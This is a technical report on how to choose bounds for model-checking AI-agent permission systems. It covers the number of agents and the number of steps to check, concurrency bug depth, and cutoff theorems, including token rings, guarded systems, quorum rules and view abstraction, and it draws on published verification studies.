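Chin and Pearce (2021) ran a similar experiment with 31 small programs in Whiley, a language in which programmers state what each function requires and guarantees. They used these statements to judge the programs' outputs, which is closer to how a model check works. They tested 1,826 mutants at five sizes. The "medium" size allowed integers from −2 to 2 and arrays of up to two elements, and the "huge" size allowed integers from −4 to 4 and arrays of up to four.

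The medium size gave the best detection rate for 23 of the 31 programs. Each test had a limit of 60 seconds, and Chin and Pearce counted a test that ran out of time as a miss. Larger sizes ran out of time more often, so their rates fell even where a longer run might have caught the mutant. The result shows which size is best for a fixed amount of computing time, but some faults may still appear only at larger sizes.

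Two of the programs scored badly at every size tested because the largest size was four and their valid inputs were all larger. The tic-tac-toe program accepts only arrays of length nine, with one element per square, and a program for a shop's cash till needed arrays of length eight. A check whose size limit excludes every valid input can run without error but never test the functions that matter.

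Numbers inside the rules cause the same problem. One mutant in a calendar program changed "day is at most 29" to "day is less than 29". Only the 29th reveals the mistake, so the experiment, whose largest integer was 4, could not detect it. Permission systems contain many such numbers, including spending limits, rate limits and the number of reviewers who must agree. The Agent Control Protocol's flood threshold caused the same problem when its model could not hold enough requests for two agents to reach the threshold together.

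The tool missed 326 mutants at every size. Chin and Pearce examined 33 of them by hand and found that nine contained a fault that a test could in principle detect. If that sample is representative, the tool missed about 90 detectable faults and caught about 1,500, a detection rate of roughly 94%. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it includes the programs with no valid small inputs, which make small checks look worse.

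### Real faults found by small checks

Real faults are more relevant than planted ones, but researchers can calculate a detection rate only for planted faults, whose total number is known. The most detailed case is a test of Galileo, a program that NASA was using to study how the International Space Station might fail. Its input is a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine to make a whole system fail. In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, Sullivan, Yang and colleagues used Alloy to generate small fault trees and compared Galileo's answers with those of a slower program designed to be easy to verify.

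They ran about 250,000 trees, each with at most five events, where an event is either a component or a gate that combines components. They started with the smallest trees, repaired or set aside every fault they found, and then allowed one more event. Testing revealed eight faults in Galileo, another three in its specification, and three more in the program they used to judge it. They could not check all the trees with six events because there are 93 million of them, which would have taken 355 years at about two minutes each.

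One fault in Galileo involved a system with a main component and two spares. Under an additional rule, the second spare failed whenever the main component did. When the main component failed, the first spare should have taken over, but Galileo treated the whole system as failed. The fault tree needed only three components and one gate. Earlier users had missed the fault because it arose from a combination of two rarely used features and the wrong answer did not look suspicious. Exhaustive checking is good at finding faults like this because it includes combinations that a tester would not think of.

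Another discovery needed a tree with only one component, on which two methods of calculating the probability of failure gave different answers. Experts had believed the methods always agreed, but the published argument for this assumed that failure probabilities were small, and people had forgotten the condition. The component had to have an unusually high failure rate to reveal the difference, so the choice of values mattered more here than the number of objects.

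These results show that small checks can find serious faults in software already in use. They do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults remained in Galileo. Sullivan and colleagues warn that software could behave wrongly just beyond the tested bound, and that testing all small inputs supports no conclusion about statistical reliability.

Chin and Pearce also found real faults, including one in Whiley's standard library. A function for replacing an item in a list checked the requested position against the space reserved for the list instead of the number of items in it. The counterexample was a list with room for one item and no items in it. As with the main fault in Galileo, the size of the counterexample had little to do with the size of the lists or systems people handle in practice.

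In a related study, *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 programs that AI agents had written for graphics processors and that had passed tests on random inputs. They found faults in 600. In 226 of these, they found the fault by choosing one position in the program's output and using a solver to compare its value with the correct one for every possible input. The first position revealed the fault in 218 of the 226.

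This experiment analysed the programs at full size, so it measured how much of the output a checker must examine, not how many objects a model must contain. It still shows that checking one small part of a system completely can reveal faults that sampling the whole system misses. A similar approach to agent permissions would follow one agent or one grant through every possible sequence of events. A few faults were much harder to find. Two of them affected only about 0.3% and 0.1% of positions, and Biberstein and colleagues found them after checking 32 and 1,289 positions respectively, using a search that prioritised corners and boundaries. Checking positions in numerical order had found neither fault after 668 and 9,083 positions respectively.

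### Why the samples favour small faults

The figure of 218 out of 226 counts only faults that the tool found, and the tool is less likely to find a fault that affects very few positions. It found no fault in another 3,341 programs, but Biberstein and colleagues report checking every position in only 1,646 of them. Some of the rest may contain faults that affect very few positions, and counting them would lower the proportion of faults that show up at the first position.

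Any collection of real faults has a similar bias. Galileo's known faults all appear with at most five events, because larger trees took too long to run. Studies of how many machines or threads it takes to reproduce reported failures can include only failures that someone reproduced and diagnosed, which is easier with few participants. The four-processor fault that Lamport and colleagues found while working on a proof by hand is a useful exception. Faults that need even more participants could be more common than their share of recorded faults, because the usual methods are unlikely to find them.

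Chin and Pearce also tested 126 short programs that the Whiley compiler is supposed to reject. Testing caught 69% of them even when the only integer was zero and every array was empty. At the largest size, it caught 84%, and most of the rest could not have failed at any size. Compiler developers write such programs to demonstrate one error as simply as possible, so this result is weak evidence about faults that designers make by accident.

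Planted faults don't have to be discovered, because the researcher knows about all of them, but each one is a single small edit. Oetsch and colleagues rely on the coupling effect, which is that tests that reveal simple mistakes often reveal complicated ones too. This is less clear for design faults, where each rule may look reasonable but the combination causes trouble. In Zhu and Wang's example of the duplicated payment, refunding an agent that seems to have failed is sensible unless its original payment goes through late. This fault needed only a coordinator and two workers, so faults caused by combinations of rules can also need few agents, though one example can't show how often they do.

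None of these samples consists of permission systems for AI agents, so applying the results to them requires judging how similar the rules are. Most permission rules mention only a few things at once, such as an agent, the grant it holds, the grant that one came from, and a message. They resemble the graph-colouring rules in this way, where checking with two nodes and two colours caught nearly every fault. The evidence for small bounds is much weaker for rules that count or compare across the whole system. If the tenth simultaneous request exhausts a shared budget, or an action needs approval from a majority of seven reviewers, a model with three participants may not contain the dangerous case.

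### Choosing numbers for a permission model

The rule of thumb from answer-set programs gives a starting point. In the running example, a worker may send a message if it holds a live grant, the planner still holds the grant that the worker's grant came from, and a reviewer has approved the message. This permission rule involves six things: the worker, the message, the worker's grant, the planner, the planner's grant and the reviewer. If the model also refers to the user by name, the total is seven, so the model should contain more than seven objects. This is only a minimum, and it comes from a different kind of program, so it does not show that eight or nine objects are enough.

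The graph-colouring results show that the types of the extra objects also matter. A sensible approach is to give each type at least one more object than any single rule mentions. The small mail model explored earlier has only one message, so it can reveal that a worker sends after revocation but not that a worker uses the approval for one message to send another. Adding a second message makes this fault possible, and adding a second planner lets the worker hold grants from two sources, a case in which designs differ on what revocation should do.

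Numbers in the rules must also fit within the bounds. If the real system blocks an agent after 100 requests, the model can use a threshold of two or three, as long as the rules work the same way whatever the threshold is. The designer should then have the checker search for a run in which one agent crosses the threshold, and another in which two agents do. If the checker finds neither, the model has the same problem as the tic-tac-toe program.

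The designer can also test a bound by planting faults in the model. Oetsch and colleagues suggest using mutants of a reference program to learn a suitable bound for testing other programs that solve the same problem. For a permission model, the designer would remove or alter one condition at a time and record the smallest numbers of agents, grants and messages that produce a counterexample. If most of the altered models fail with two agents, a few need three, and the check can run with four, the designer has some margin. If several fail only with four agents, the bound is probably too small, because similar mistakes could easily need a fifth.

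If a mutant never fails, raising one bound at a time helps to show whether the bounds are too small or there is another cause, such as a redundant removed condition or properties that are too weak. The Sokoban results are a reason to keep raising the bounds for at least two steps after the results stop changing, and to confirm that each step allows new arrangements of grants. Once an exhaustive check becomes too slow, random runs with more agents are worth adding, especially if the last increase still caught new mutants.

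## Choosing how many steps to explore: evidence on bug depth

A check can include enough agents and messages and still stop too early, as a four-step search of the small mail model would. Evidence about how many steps are enough is easy to misread because researchers measure the difficulty of a fault in different ways. Some count the steps in the shortest counterexample, and others count how often the run switches between participants. Others use bug depth, which is the smallest number of ordering constraints between events that is enough to trigger the fault. A fault with a small bug depth can still take many steps to reach.

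### Three measures of one fault

The earlier mail model treated delegation and revocation as single steps, but real software often carries out each of them in stages. Suppose the planner first checks that its own grant is live and then, in a separate step, writes the mail worker's grant. Revocation first marks the planner's grant as withdrawn and then deletes every grant derived from it. Once a revocation has finished, no grant derived from the withdrawn one should be live. The following order violates this invariant:

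1. The planner checks its grant and finds it live.
2. The revocation marks the planner's grant as withdrawn.
3. The revocation looks for derived grants to delete and finds none.
4. The planner writes the mail worker's grant.

The counterexample has four steps and two switches, from the planner to the revocation and back. Only the first switch is a preemption, which means the planner could have continued when the revocation took over. The revocation had finished before the second switch.

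The bug has depth two. The planner's check must come before the marking, and the deletion must come before the planner's write. Neither constraint is enough alone. If only the first holds, the planner may write the new grant before the deletion, which then removes it. If only the second holds, the whole revocation may finish before the planner's check, which then fails.

Small changes to the model affect the three measures differently:

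| Version of the fault | Steps | Switches | Preemptions | Bug depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's grant survives the revocation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, but the revocation first deletes ten older grants one at a time | 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The first version, continued until the worker sends a message | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

In the last version, the worker requests approval, the reviewer approves and the worker sends. These events can only happen in that order, so they add steps and switches but no constraints. A finding that most faults have a depth of one or two therefore doesn't tell a designer how many steps to explore. TLC also uses "depth" for the length of the search, so the depth of 15 that Fernandez reports is a search length rather than a bug depth.

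### Finding faults of small depth at random

Bug depth makes the success rate of random testing predictable. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) introduced probabilistic concurrency testing for programs with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. The tester chooses a depth d to look for. The scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that can proceed. At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread to a priority below all the initial ones. If the program has at most n threads and takes at most k steps, each run finds a given bug of depth d with probability at least 1/(n·k^(d−1)).

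The factor 1/n comes from the chance that the right thread starts with the lowest priority. Each factor 1/k is the chance that a priority change falls on the right step. The four-step revocation race has two threads and a depth of two, so the guaranteed probability is 1/(2 × 4) = 1/8. This is also the exact probability, because the planner must start with the higher priority (a chance of 1/2) and lose it right after its first step (a chance of 1/4).

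Tossing a coin at each step would also find this small race one time in eight. If the revocation has ten older grants to delete, coin tossing finds the race once in 4,096 runs, because the tosses must select the planner once and the revocation eleven times in a row. The priority method finds it once in 28 runs, because the longest possible run has 14 steps.

For three threads and 100 steps, the guarantee gives these figures:

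| Bug depth | Minimum chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/300 | About 900 |
| 3 | 1/30,000 | About 90,000 |

If each run finds a particular bug with probability p, the chance that m independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/p. That many runs therefore have a 95% chance of detecting the bug if it exists, but only for the inputs tested. For a permission system, these inputs include the number of agents, their initial grants and the requests they make.

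Success rates can be far higher than the guaranteed minimum, because several orders of events may trigger the same fault. Burckhardt and colleagues measured this across a million runs of each program. For a depth-2 fault in Dryad, a Microsoft system for distributing computations, the guaranteed minimum was about 2 in 100,000, but the fault occurred in 16% of runs. It never occurred in a million runs under heavy load without control over the order of events.

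Agents that communicate by messages need a different version of the guarantee, because treating every message handler as a thread would make n very large. In *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) prove that the probability of exposing a fault of depth d is at least 1/(w²·m^(d−1)), where m is the number of events in a run and w is the largest number of events that could happen at the same time. They define depth slightly differently, as the length of the shortest sequence of events enough to expose the fault.

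In an example from Kulahcioglu Ozkan and colleagues, one part of a system sends a last entry to a logger while another part tells the logger to close its files. If the instruction to close arrives first, the logger crashes. Other machines make no difference unless they add events that could happen at the same time. If fifty agents never have more than three events ready at once, a run of 100 events has at least a 1 in 900 chance of revealing a given depth-2 fault, so about 2,700 runs would give a 95% chance. The researchers also found faults in ZooKeeper and Cassandra, two widely used distributed systems, and their method usually did better than simple random testing.

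### How complex known ordering faults are

These guarantees are practical only if real faults have small depths. Much of the evidence comes from studies that counted preemptions instead of depth. In *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, Musuvathi and Qadeer (2007) searched every run with no preemptions, then every run with one, and so on, without limiting the number of steps. They found 16 faults in five programs, nine of them previously unknown. Three faults needed no preemptions, seven needed one, five needed two and one needed three.

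Limiting preemptions greatly reduces the search. If n threads each take at most k steps, of which at most b can make the thread wait or end, the number of runs with c preemptions is at most C(nk, c) × (nb + c)!. The first factor is the number of ways to place the preemptions, and the second is the number of ways to order the resulting pieces. Two threads of 50 steps each can interleave in about 10^29 ways. If neither ever has to wait for the other, at most 118,800 of these have exactly two preemptions.

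The counts would be higher if they included all switches, not only preemptions. One of the Dryad faults occurred when the main thread deleted a communication channel that a worker was still using. The run that exposed it had one preemption and six other switches. An earlier method by Qadeer and Rehof (2005) limits the number of uninterrupted stretches of activity, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with that limit. This run has eight such stretches.

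Thomson, Donaldson and Betts (2015), in *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers*, made an independent comparison using 49 programs with known faults. They allowed each method up to 100,000 runs on almost every program:

| Method | Programs in which it found the fault |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic concurrency testing, set to depth 3 | 48 |
| Limiting departures from a fixed order of turns | 45 |
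| Choosing a thread at random at every step | 43 |
| Limiting preemptions | 38 |
| Depth-first search with no limit | 33 |

Of the 45 faults that the bounded searches found, 44 needed at most two preemptions and one needed three. Another fault in the collection reportedly needs at least five, and is probably the one that every method missed.

The results support the view that most known ordering faults are simple. But naive random choice did surprisingly well partly because many of the test programs were easy. It triggered the fault in about half of the runs or more in 18 of them. Thomson and colleagues also had to leave out eight programs, including some that used network communication or several processes. Agent permission systems commonly use both, so the results are only indirect evidence about them.

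More recent work also favours random search. *Fray* (2025) describes a tool that controls the order of events in programs for the Java virtual machine. On 53 programs with known faults, its random search found 70% more faults than JPF, an established model checker for Java. This compares whole tools, so some of the difference may come from how well each one handles the programs' features.

As with numbers of agents, the search method affects which faults are recorded. Burckhardt and colleagues found new faults in Firefox and Internet Explorer with their scheduler set to depth 1. This shows that faults of depth 1 survive in heavily tested software, but it gives little evidence of how many deeper ones remain.

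### Short file-system tests and a 35-step database fault

File systems provide evidence about how many operations it takes to reveal a fault. After a power failure, a file system should recover every file it had confirmed as saved. In *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied 26 violations of this rule that users had reported in Linux over five years. They could reproduce 24 of the faults on a newly created file system with three or fewer core operations, such as writing, linking or renaming a file.

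Three steps may still be too few, because the count leaves out preparatory operations and the commands that save data to disk. One of their examples with two core operations has seven commands in total, because the test must also create two directories and a file and save the results twice. A model that represents each command and the simulated crash that follows as separate steps would need a bound of at least eight.

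Of the two exceptions, one needed a special command that the tests did not include, and the other appeared only when 3,000 links to files already existed. A model could include the second case without 3,000 extra steps by starting from a state in which the links exist. Similarly, the designer of a permission model can start some searches with a long delegation chain or an almost exhausted budget.

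Mohan and colleagues chose their bounds to reproduce the known faults, so the 24 successes do not independently confirm that the bounds were large enough. The ten new faults that the tests found in Linux file systems over two days are better evidence. Three needed one core operation, three needed two and four needed three. Small tests do find serious faults, but the number of faults does not fall as the number of operations rises to the limit of three, so faults that need four may well remain.

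*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes a fault in Amazon's DynamoDB database whose shortest counterexample was much longer, at 35 high-level steps. An engineer modelled how the database copies data and recovers from failures, then checked the model with TLC on ten machines. TLC found that a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps, interleaved with other processing, could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed the fault.

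A search limited to 20 or 30 steps would also have missed the fault. The engineers rejected the idea that such a long sequence was too unlikely to matter, because they had seen many equally complicated combinations of events in Amazon's running systems. The published account does not give the fault's bug depth. It could be much smaller than 35, since many of the steps may be ordinary processing that follows automatically once a few events happen in the wrong order.

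### When a step bound stops mattering

A search that visits every reachable state, as TLC's does when it empties its queue, needs no step bound, so the designer does not need to know in advance whether a fault takes five steps or 35 to reach.

Step bounds still matter when a search cannot finish, or when a tool sets one by default, as Alloy does. A model can also bound steps indirectly, as the Agent Control Protocol model does by limiting the ledger and the clock.

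A search with a step bound can be complete if the bound is high enough. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2004), in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, call such a bound a completeness threshold. If no counterexample exists within that many steps, the property holds for runs of every length. Every finite model has a threshold for each property written in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for requirements on sequences of states.

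For an invariant, a suitable threshold is the diameter of the state graph, which for a search from the starting states is the length of the shortest route to the farthest reachable state. The corrected mail model has nine states, and the farthest is five steps from the start, so a five-step search is enough to prove or refute any invariant of that model. A liveness property may need more steps, because its counterexample can be a loop that never reaches the required event.

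These thresholds are hard to compute because the diameter depends on the whole state graph, which a step-bounded search is meant to avoid exploring. To confirm that ten steps are enough, a solver must show that every state reachable in eleven steps is also reachable in ten or fewer. This is harder than the solver's usual task of finding one counterexample, because it has to compare every eleven-step path with all the shorter ones. Finding the smallest threshold for a particular property is at least as hard as checking the property itself.

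A solver can more easily look for the longest path that never repeats a state. The length of that path is also a safe threshold, but it can be far too large to use. Suppose ten independent grants can each be on or off, and each step changes one of them. Any pattern is at most ten steps from any other, but the longest path without repeats visits all 1,024 patterns and takes 1,023 steps.

Sometimes a model's rules provide a threshold directly. Suppose a model has four grants that can each be issued once and revoked once, and two messages that can each be requested, approved and sent once. No run can have more than 4 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 14 steps, so a search of 14 steps is complete for that model.

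Mathematical analysis can also help designers choose how many steps to explore for some designs. *Verifying Safety of Synchronous Fault-Tolerant Algorithms by Bounded Model Checking* shows that many algorithms that run in rounds have a bounded diameter however many processes take part. Agents usually act at their own pace, so a designer cannot assume that this result applies to them.

### Choosing a step bound for a permission model

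The best choice is usually to set no step bound and let the search visit every state. A growing log can prevent this, but the designer can often replace the log with the few facts that the properties use. For example, a yes-or-no variable can record whether any message has gone out under a withdrawn grant.

If the search is still too large, limiting disruptive events may work better than limiting steps. *Testing Consensus Implementations using Communication Closure* (Drăgoi, Enea and colleagues, 2020) describes random tests organised by the number of failures in a run and how quickly the system recovered. The tests found previously unknown faults in production systems. A permission model could similarly allow at most two revocations and one lost message, but any number of ordinary steps. With two revocations, the second can interrupt the system's response to the first.

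When the tool requires a number of steps, the designer can work one out from the sequences the system must handle. With delegation and revocation split into stages as above, one full cycle in the mail example has eight steps:

- The user authorises the planner: one step.
- The planner delegates to the mail worker: two steps.
- The worker requests approval, the reviewer approves and the worker sends: three steps.
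- The user revokes the planner's grant: two steps.

Faults that involve state left over from an earlier grant take more than one cycle to appear. Suppose the reviewer approves a message, the user revokes the grant before the worker sends it, and the user later authorises the planner again. If the design cancels approvals when it revokes grants, the worker should not be able to use the old approval. A run in which it does takes 11 steps: five up to the approval, two to revoke, three to authorise and delegate again, and one to send. Alloy's default of ten steps would miss it. A bound of 16 allows two full cycles, and each additional link in the delegation chain adds two steps per cycle.

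The designer can then test the bound the same way they tested the number of agents, by removing one rule at a time and noting how long the counterexamples are. The checker should also be able to find a run that completes both cycles. These tests don't prove that 16 steps are enough, so the designer should use a completeness threshold if one is available.

Random runs with controlled priorities can then cover longer sequences and more agents. If a tester reports the depth setting and the number of threads, steps and runs, readers can calculate the chance of missing a fault of that depth. For a breadth-first search that ran out of time, the step bound to report is the last level the checker finished, because some states at the next level were still in the queue, even if others had been checked.

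## Looking for a theorem that makes a small check complete

For some designs, a mathematical proof can show that any fault in a large system would also appear in a small one, so checking the small one covers every size. Planted faults and random runs can make a bound look reasonable, but they cannot rule out a fault that needs one more agent than the bound allows. The proofs rest on conditions that many permission systems break, so a designer needs to know those conditions as well as the size to check.

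A parameterized system is a family of systems M(1), M(2), M(3) and so on that share one design and differ only in the number of participants. The parameterized verification problem is to decide, given the design and a property, whether M(n) has the property for every n. A number c is a cutoff if, whenever M(1) through M(c) all have the property, every larger system has it too.

By this definition, every design has a cutoff for every property. If no system in the family fails, 1 is a cutoff. If the smallest failing system has 17 agents, 17 is a cutoff. It is hard to find a cutoff without already knowing whether any system fails. A cutoff theorem gives one number that works for a whole class of designs and properties.

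### Why no method works for every design

Namjoshi (1998), in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, recounts how Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm solves the parameterized verification problem for every design. They had a ring of n participants simulate n steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts, so no algorithm can decide for every design whether a ring of some size goes wrong.

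Esparza (2014) gives a short proof in *Keeping a Crowd Safe* that is easy to picture with agents. The agents stand in a row, and each represents one cell of a Turing machine's tape. An agent stores the symbol in its cell, whether the machine's reading head is there and, if so, the machine's current state. Neighbours exchange messages to move the head. The designer then forbids any agent from reaching the machine's accepting state. If the machine needs 5,000 cells to accept its input, a row of 5,000 agents violates the rule, but no shorter row does. If the machine never accepts, no row violates it. A method that worked for every design would therefore determine which machines accept, which no method can do for all machines.

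The result also rules out a general formula for computing cutoffs. Each agent in the row has finitely many states, so a designer who could compute a cutoff could decide every case by checking every size up to it. But theorems for restricted classes of designs and proofs for particular designs remain possible.

The simulation works only if agents can tell their left neighbour from their right. Esparza explains that if the agents are instead interchangeable and have finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether some number of them can bring one agent into an unsafe state, even if every agent can broadcast to all the others. The algorithm works backwards from the smallest unsafe configuration, a single agent in the unsafe state. It finds the smallest configurations that could lead there in one step, then in two, and so on. Adding agents to one of these configurations never stops it from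 leading to an unsafe state, so the algorithm only needs to list the smallest ones. The list always stops growing eventually, but with broadcasts the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Token rings, and a violation replayed in a smaller ring

In 1995, Emerson and Namjoshi proved a cutoff theorem for agents that are arranged in a ring and take turns. The agents all run the same program and interact only by passing a single token clockwise. The token carries no information, and an agent that holds it must eventually pass it on. The property being checked must not refer to the next step, because larger rings take more steps to do the same thing.

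The cutoff depends on how many agents the property mentions together:

| The property concerns | Example | Agents mentioned + stand-ins | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent on its own | Every agent that asks for access eventually gets it | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Each agent and the next one | Neighbours never act at the same time | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Any two agents | No two agents send mail at the same time | 2 + 2 | 4 |
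| An agent, the next one and any other | Agents act in order around the ring | 3 + 2 | 5 |

The proof works because a group of neighbouring agents looks like a single agent from outside. The token goes in at one end and later comes out at the other. One stand-in can therefore replace each group of agents that the property does not mention. If the property mentions two agents on opposite sides of a ring, the agents between them form two groups, so the check needs two stand-ins and four agents in all.

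For example, suppose an agent may start sending mail only while it holds the token, and should finish before passing the token on. In a faulty version, it can pass the token on while it is still sending. The table shows how this breaks the rule that no two agents send at once in a ring of ten, numbered 0 to 9, and how a ring of four replays the violation:

| Ring of ten | Ring of four |
|---|---|
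| Agent 0 receives the token and starts sending | Agent 0 receives the token and starts sending |
| Agent 0 passes the token to agent 1 while still sending | Agent 0 passes the token to agent 1 while still sending |
| Agents 1 to 5 pass the token along until agent 6 receives it | Agent 1 holds the token for a while, then passes it to agent 2 |
| Agent 6 starts sending, and agent 0 is still sending | Agent 2 starts sending, and agent 0 is still sending |

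In the small ring, agent 2 stands in for agent 6, agent 1 for agents 1 to 5, and agent 3 for agents 7 to 9, which do nothing in this run. The replay depends on the theorem's conditions. Agent 1 can always pass the token on, because every holder eventually must. Agent 2 receives the same token whether it came through one agent or five, because the token carries no information. If the token counted its hops, agent 6 would receive it with a count of six and agent 2 with a count of two. The small check would then miss a fault that appeared only at a count of six.

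This fault also appears in a ring of two, so a ring of four is larger than this design needs, but the theorem shows that four is enough whatever program the agents run. The replay also works in the other direction, so a counterexample in the ring of four is a real fault in every larger ring. Rings of two or three need their own checks if the system might be that small.

The theorem fails if the token carries even one bit. Namjoshi proves that the problem is then undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. In the proof, the agents jointly store two counters. Each agent keeps one bit per counter, and a counter's value is the number of agents whose bit for it is set. One agent runs a program and sends instructions such as "add one" around the ring, encoded as sequences of tokens. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer. The signed tokens that agents use to prove what they may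 do usually list the permitted actions, so they carry far more than one bit and the ring theorem does not cover them.

### Steps that depend on what other agents are doing

Many permission rules let an agent act only if others are in suitable states. For example, a request may go ahead if some reviewer is on duty, or an agent may edit a file if no other agent is editing it. Computer scientists call such conditions guards. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes two cutoffs that Emerson and Kahlon proved for systems with guards. If each agent has |Q| possible states, the cutoff is |Q| + 2 when every guard has the form "some other agent is in one of these states". It is 2|Q| + 1 when every guard has the form "all other agents are in these states", provided that an agent can stay in its initial state forever and never blocks another agent while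 in that state.

Checking |Q| + 2 agents is enough because an extra agent can never make a "some other agent" guard false. If a run of a large system violates an invariant about two agents, a system of this size can reproduce the violation. For each state that any agent reaches in the large run, the small system has one agent that copies the first agent to reach that state and then stays there. These agents, at most |Q| of them, keep true every guard that was true in the large run. Two more agents copy the pair that violates the invariant.

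For "all other agents" guards, the argument instead relies on removing agents, which can never make such a guard false. An invariant about two agents can therefore be checked with only those two, since all the others can be deleted from the run. Checking for deadlocks takes more agents, because the ones that block each other must stay. Keeping two agents in each occupied state is enough, or one if the state held only one, because another agent in the same state can block an agent, but an agent can't block itself. That leaves at most 2|Q| agents, plus one if the property follows a particular agent.

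Suppose a worker has six states: no grant, granted, waiting for approval, approved, sent and revoked. The two cutoffs are then eight and thirteen workers. If the checker distinguishes workers by name, thirteen workers have about 13 billion combinations of states. If it stores only how many workers are in each state, there are 8,568 combinations for thirteen workers and 1,287 for eight, so a check of either size is easy.

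*Parameterized Verification and Repair of Concurrent Systems* (Sakr, 2021) improves the cutoffs for both kinds of guard and extends the approach to properties that require a bounded wait. But no improvement can cover every system that mixes the two kinds, because mixing them makes the problem undecidable again. A rule such as "send if some reviewer is on duty and no other agent is sending" puts a design outside both theorems.

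### Features that void a cutoff

A designer who wants to rely on one of these theorems should look for four features that commonly break its conditions:

- Agents have ordered identities. If agent 7 can send instructions specifically to agent 8, a row of agents can behave like the tape of a Turing machine. The ring theorem allows agents to have an order only because they cannot use it to exchange information.
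- Agents store or exchange unbounded data. A log or counter that can grow forever gives an agent infinitely many states, so |Q| + 2 is no longer a number. The ring theorem does allow unbounded data inside an agent, but not in the token.
- The pattern of connections changes. A proof for a ring does not apply if agents can create helpers or choose new partners during a run. Even fixed connections can cause trouble. If broadcasts reach only an agent's neighbours and chains of neighbours can be arbitrarily long, Bloem and colleagues report that it is generally undecidable whether any agent can reach a given state.
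- Guards count agents. "Some other agent has approved" fits the theorem for guards, but "at least three agents have approved" does not.

A design with one of these features may still have a small cutoff, but the designer needs another way to prove it. For rules that involve counting, researchers have developed a method that covers every number of participants without a cutoff.

### Quorum rules

A small check can miss a fault in a counting rule because different formulas can give the same number at small sizes. Suppose a system has n reviewers, at most t of them compromised, and n > 3t. Two requests conflict, and each honest reviewer approves at most one of them. The designer should require n − t approvals but writes 2t + 1 by mistake. With four reviewers, one of them compromised, both formulas give three. The conflicting requests cannot both pass, because each would need at least two honest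 approvals and there are only three honest reviewers.

With five reviewers, the mistaken formula still requires only three approvals. Two honest reviewers can approve one request, the other two can approve a conflicting one, and the compromised reviewer can approve both, so both requests pass. The correct formula requires four approvals, which prevents this. With four reviewers, both formulas require three approvals, so a check of that size would not reveal the mistake.

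*Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2023) describes how to check rules like this for all values of n and t at once. A threshold automaton is a diagram of the stages a participant can go through, in which some steps require a minimum number of messages. In one example, a participant forwards a message after receiving it from t + 1 others, at least one of whom must be honest, and accepts it after receiving it from n − t. The model records only how many participants are at each stage, and treats n, t and the actual number of faulty participants as unknown whole numbers.

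The method bounds the shape of a run instead of the number of participants. The number of messages sent never falls, so a threshold stays crossed once the participants have crossed it. With two thresholds, only a few orders of crossing are possible. Between crossings, steps can change places without affecting the final result, so the checker can group all the steps of one kind into a single step that some number of participants take. In one example, a run of eight partly interleaved steps of four kinds becomes a run of four grouped steps. A solver then looks for values of n, t and the group sizes that lead to a violation. If it finds none for any order of crossing, the property holds for every number of participants.

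When participants act together in rounds, the method can bound the number of rounds instead. In one algorithm, the system can take f + 1 rounds to reach a certain state if participants crash one after another, where f is the number of crashes, but only two rounds if most of them crash together. For the published algorithms that Konnov and colleagues examined, one to eight rounds were enough to reach every reachable state, depending on the algorithm. No general procedure can find such a bound for every design.

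The argument for unsynchronised participants works only if counts never fall. If reviewers can withdraw approvals, a count can drop back below its threshold, and the designer can't use this method without changing the model.

### Finding the cutoff for a particular design

A general theorem's cutoff has to hold for the worst design in its class, so it can be too large to use. An alternative is to look for a cutoff while checking a particular design. Kaiser, Kroening and Wahl introduced such a method in 2010 for programs with interchangeable threads. It adds threads until a backward search confirms that larger systems can reach nothing new. *All for the Price of Few*, by Abdulla, Haziza and Holík, describes a related method that also handles agents arranged in rows, rings and trees.

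The paper's method, view abstraction, considers only a few of a system's agents at a time. The paper demonstrates it on Burns' protocol, which lets any number of processes, arranged in a row, take turns using a shared resource. Each process is at one of six places in its program, and a process at place 6 is using the resource. The string 1142 gives the places of four processes. If a view can include at most two processes, the views of 1142 are 1, 2, 4, 11, 12, 14 and 42, each formed by deleting the other processes from the string. The protocol fails if a reachable string contains two 6s, so the view to look for is 66.

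All processes start at place 1, so the first views are 1 and 11. The method then repeats three operations:

1. Build every string of up to three processes whose views are all in the current set. At first, the longest is 111.
2. Take every possible step from these strings. From 111, these lead to 211, 121 and 112.
3. Add the views of the resulting strings to the set. This adds 2, 12 and 21.

For Burns' protocol, the set stops growing when it contains every view except 65 and 66. Therefore, two processes can never use the resource at once, however long the row of processes is.

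Strings of three are long enough because each step depends on few processes. A new view of two processes depends on those two and at most one more, whose state makes the step possible. If a step requires all processes on one side to be in certain states, removing some of those processes cannot prevent it.

The set may also include views that no real run produces. With a window of one, all six places are reachable, so the method cannot rule out 66 and has to widen the window to two. It also runs an ordinary exhaustive search at each size, which will eventually find a real violation if there is one.

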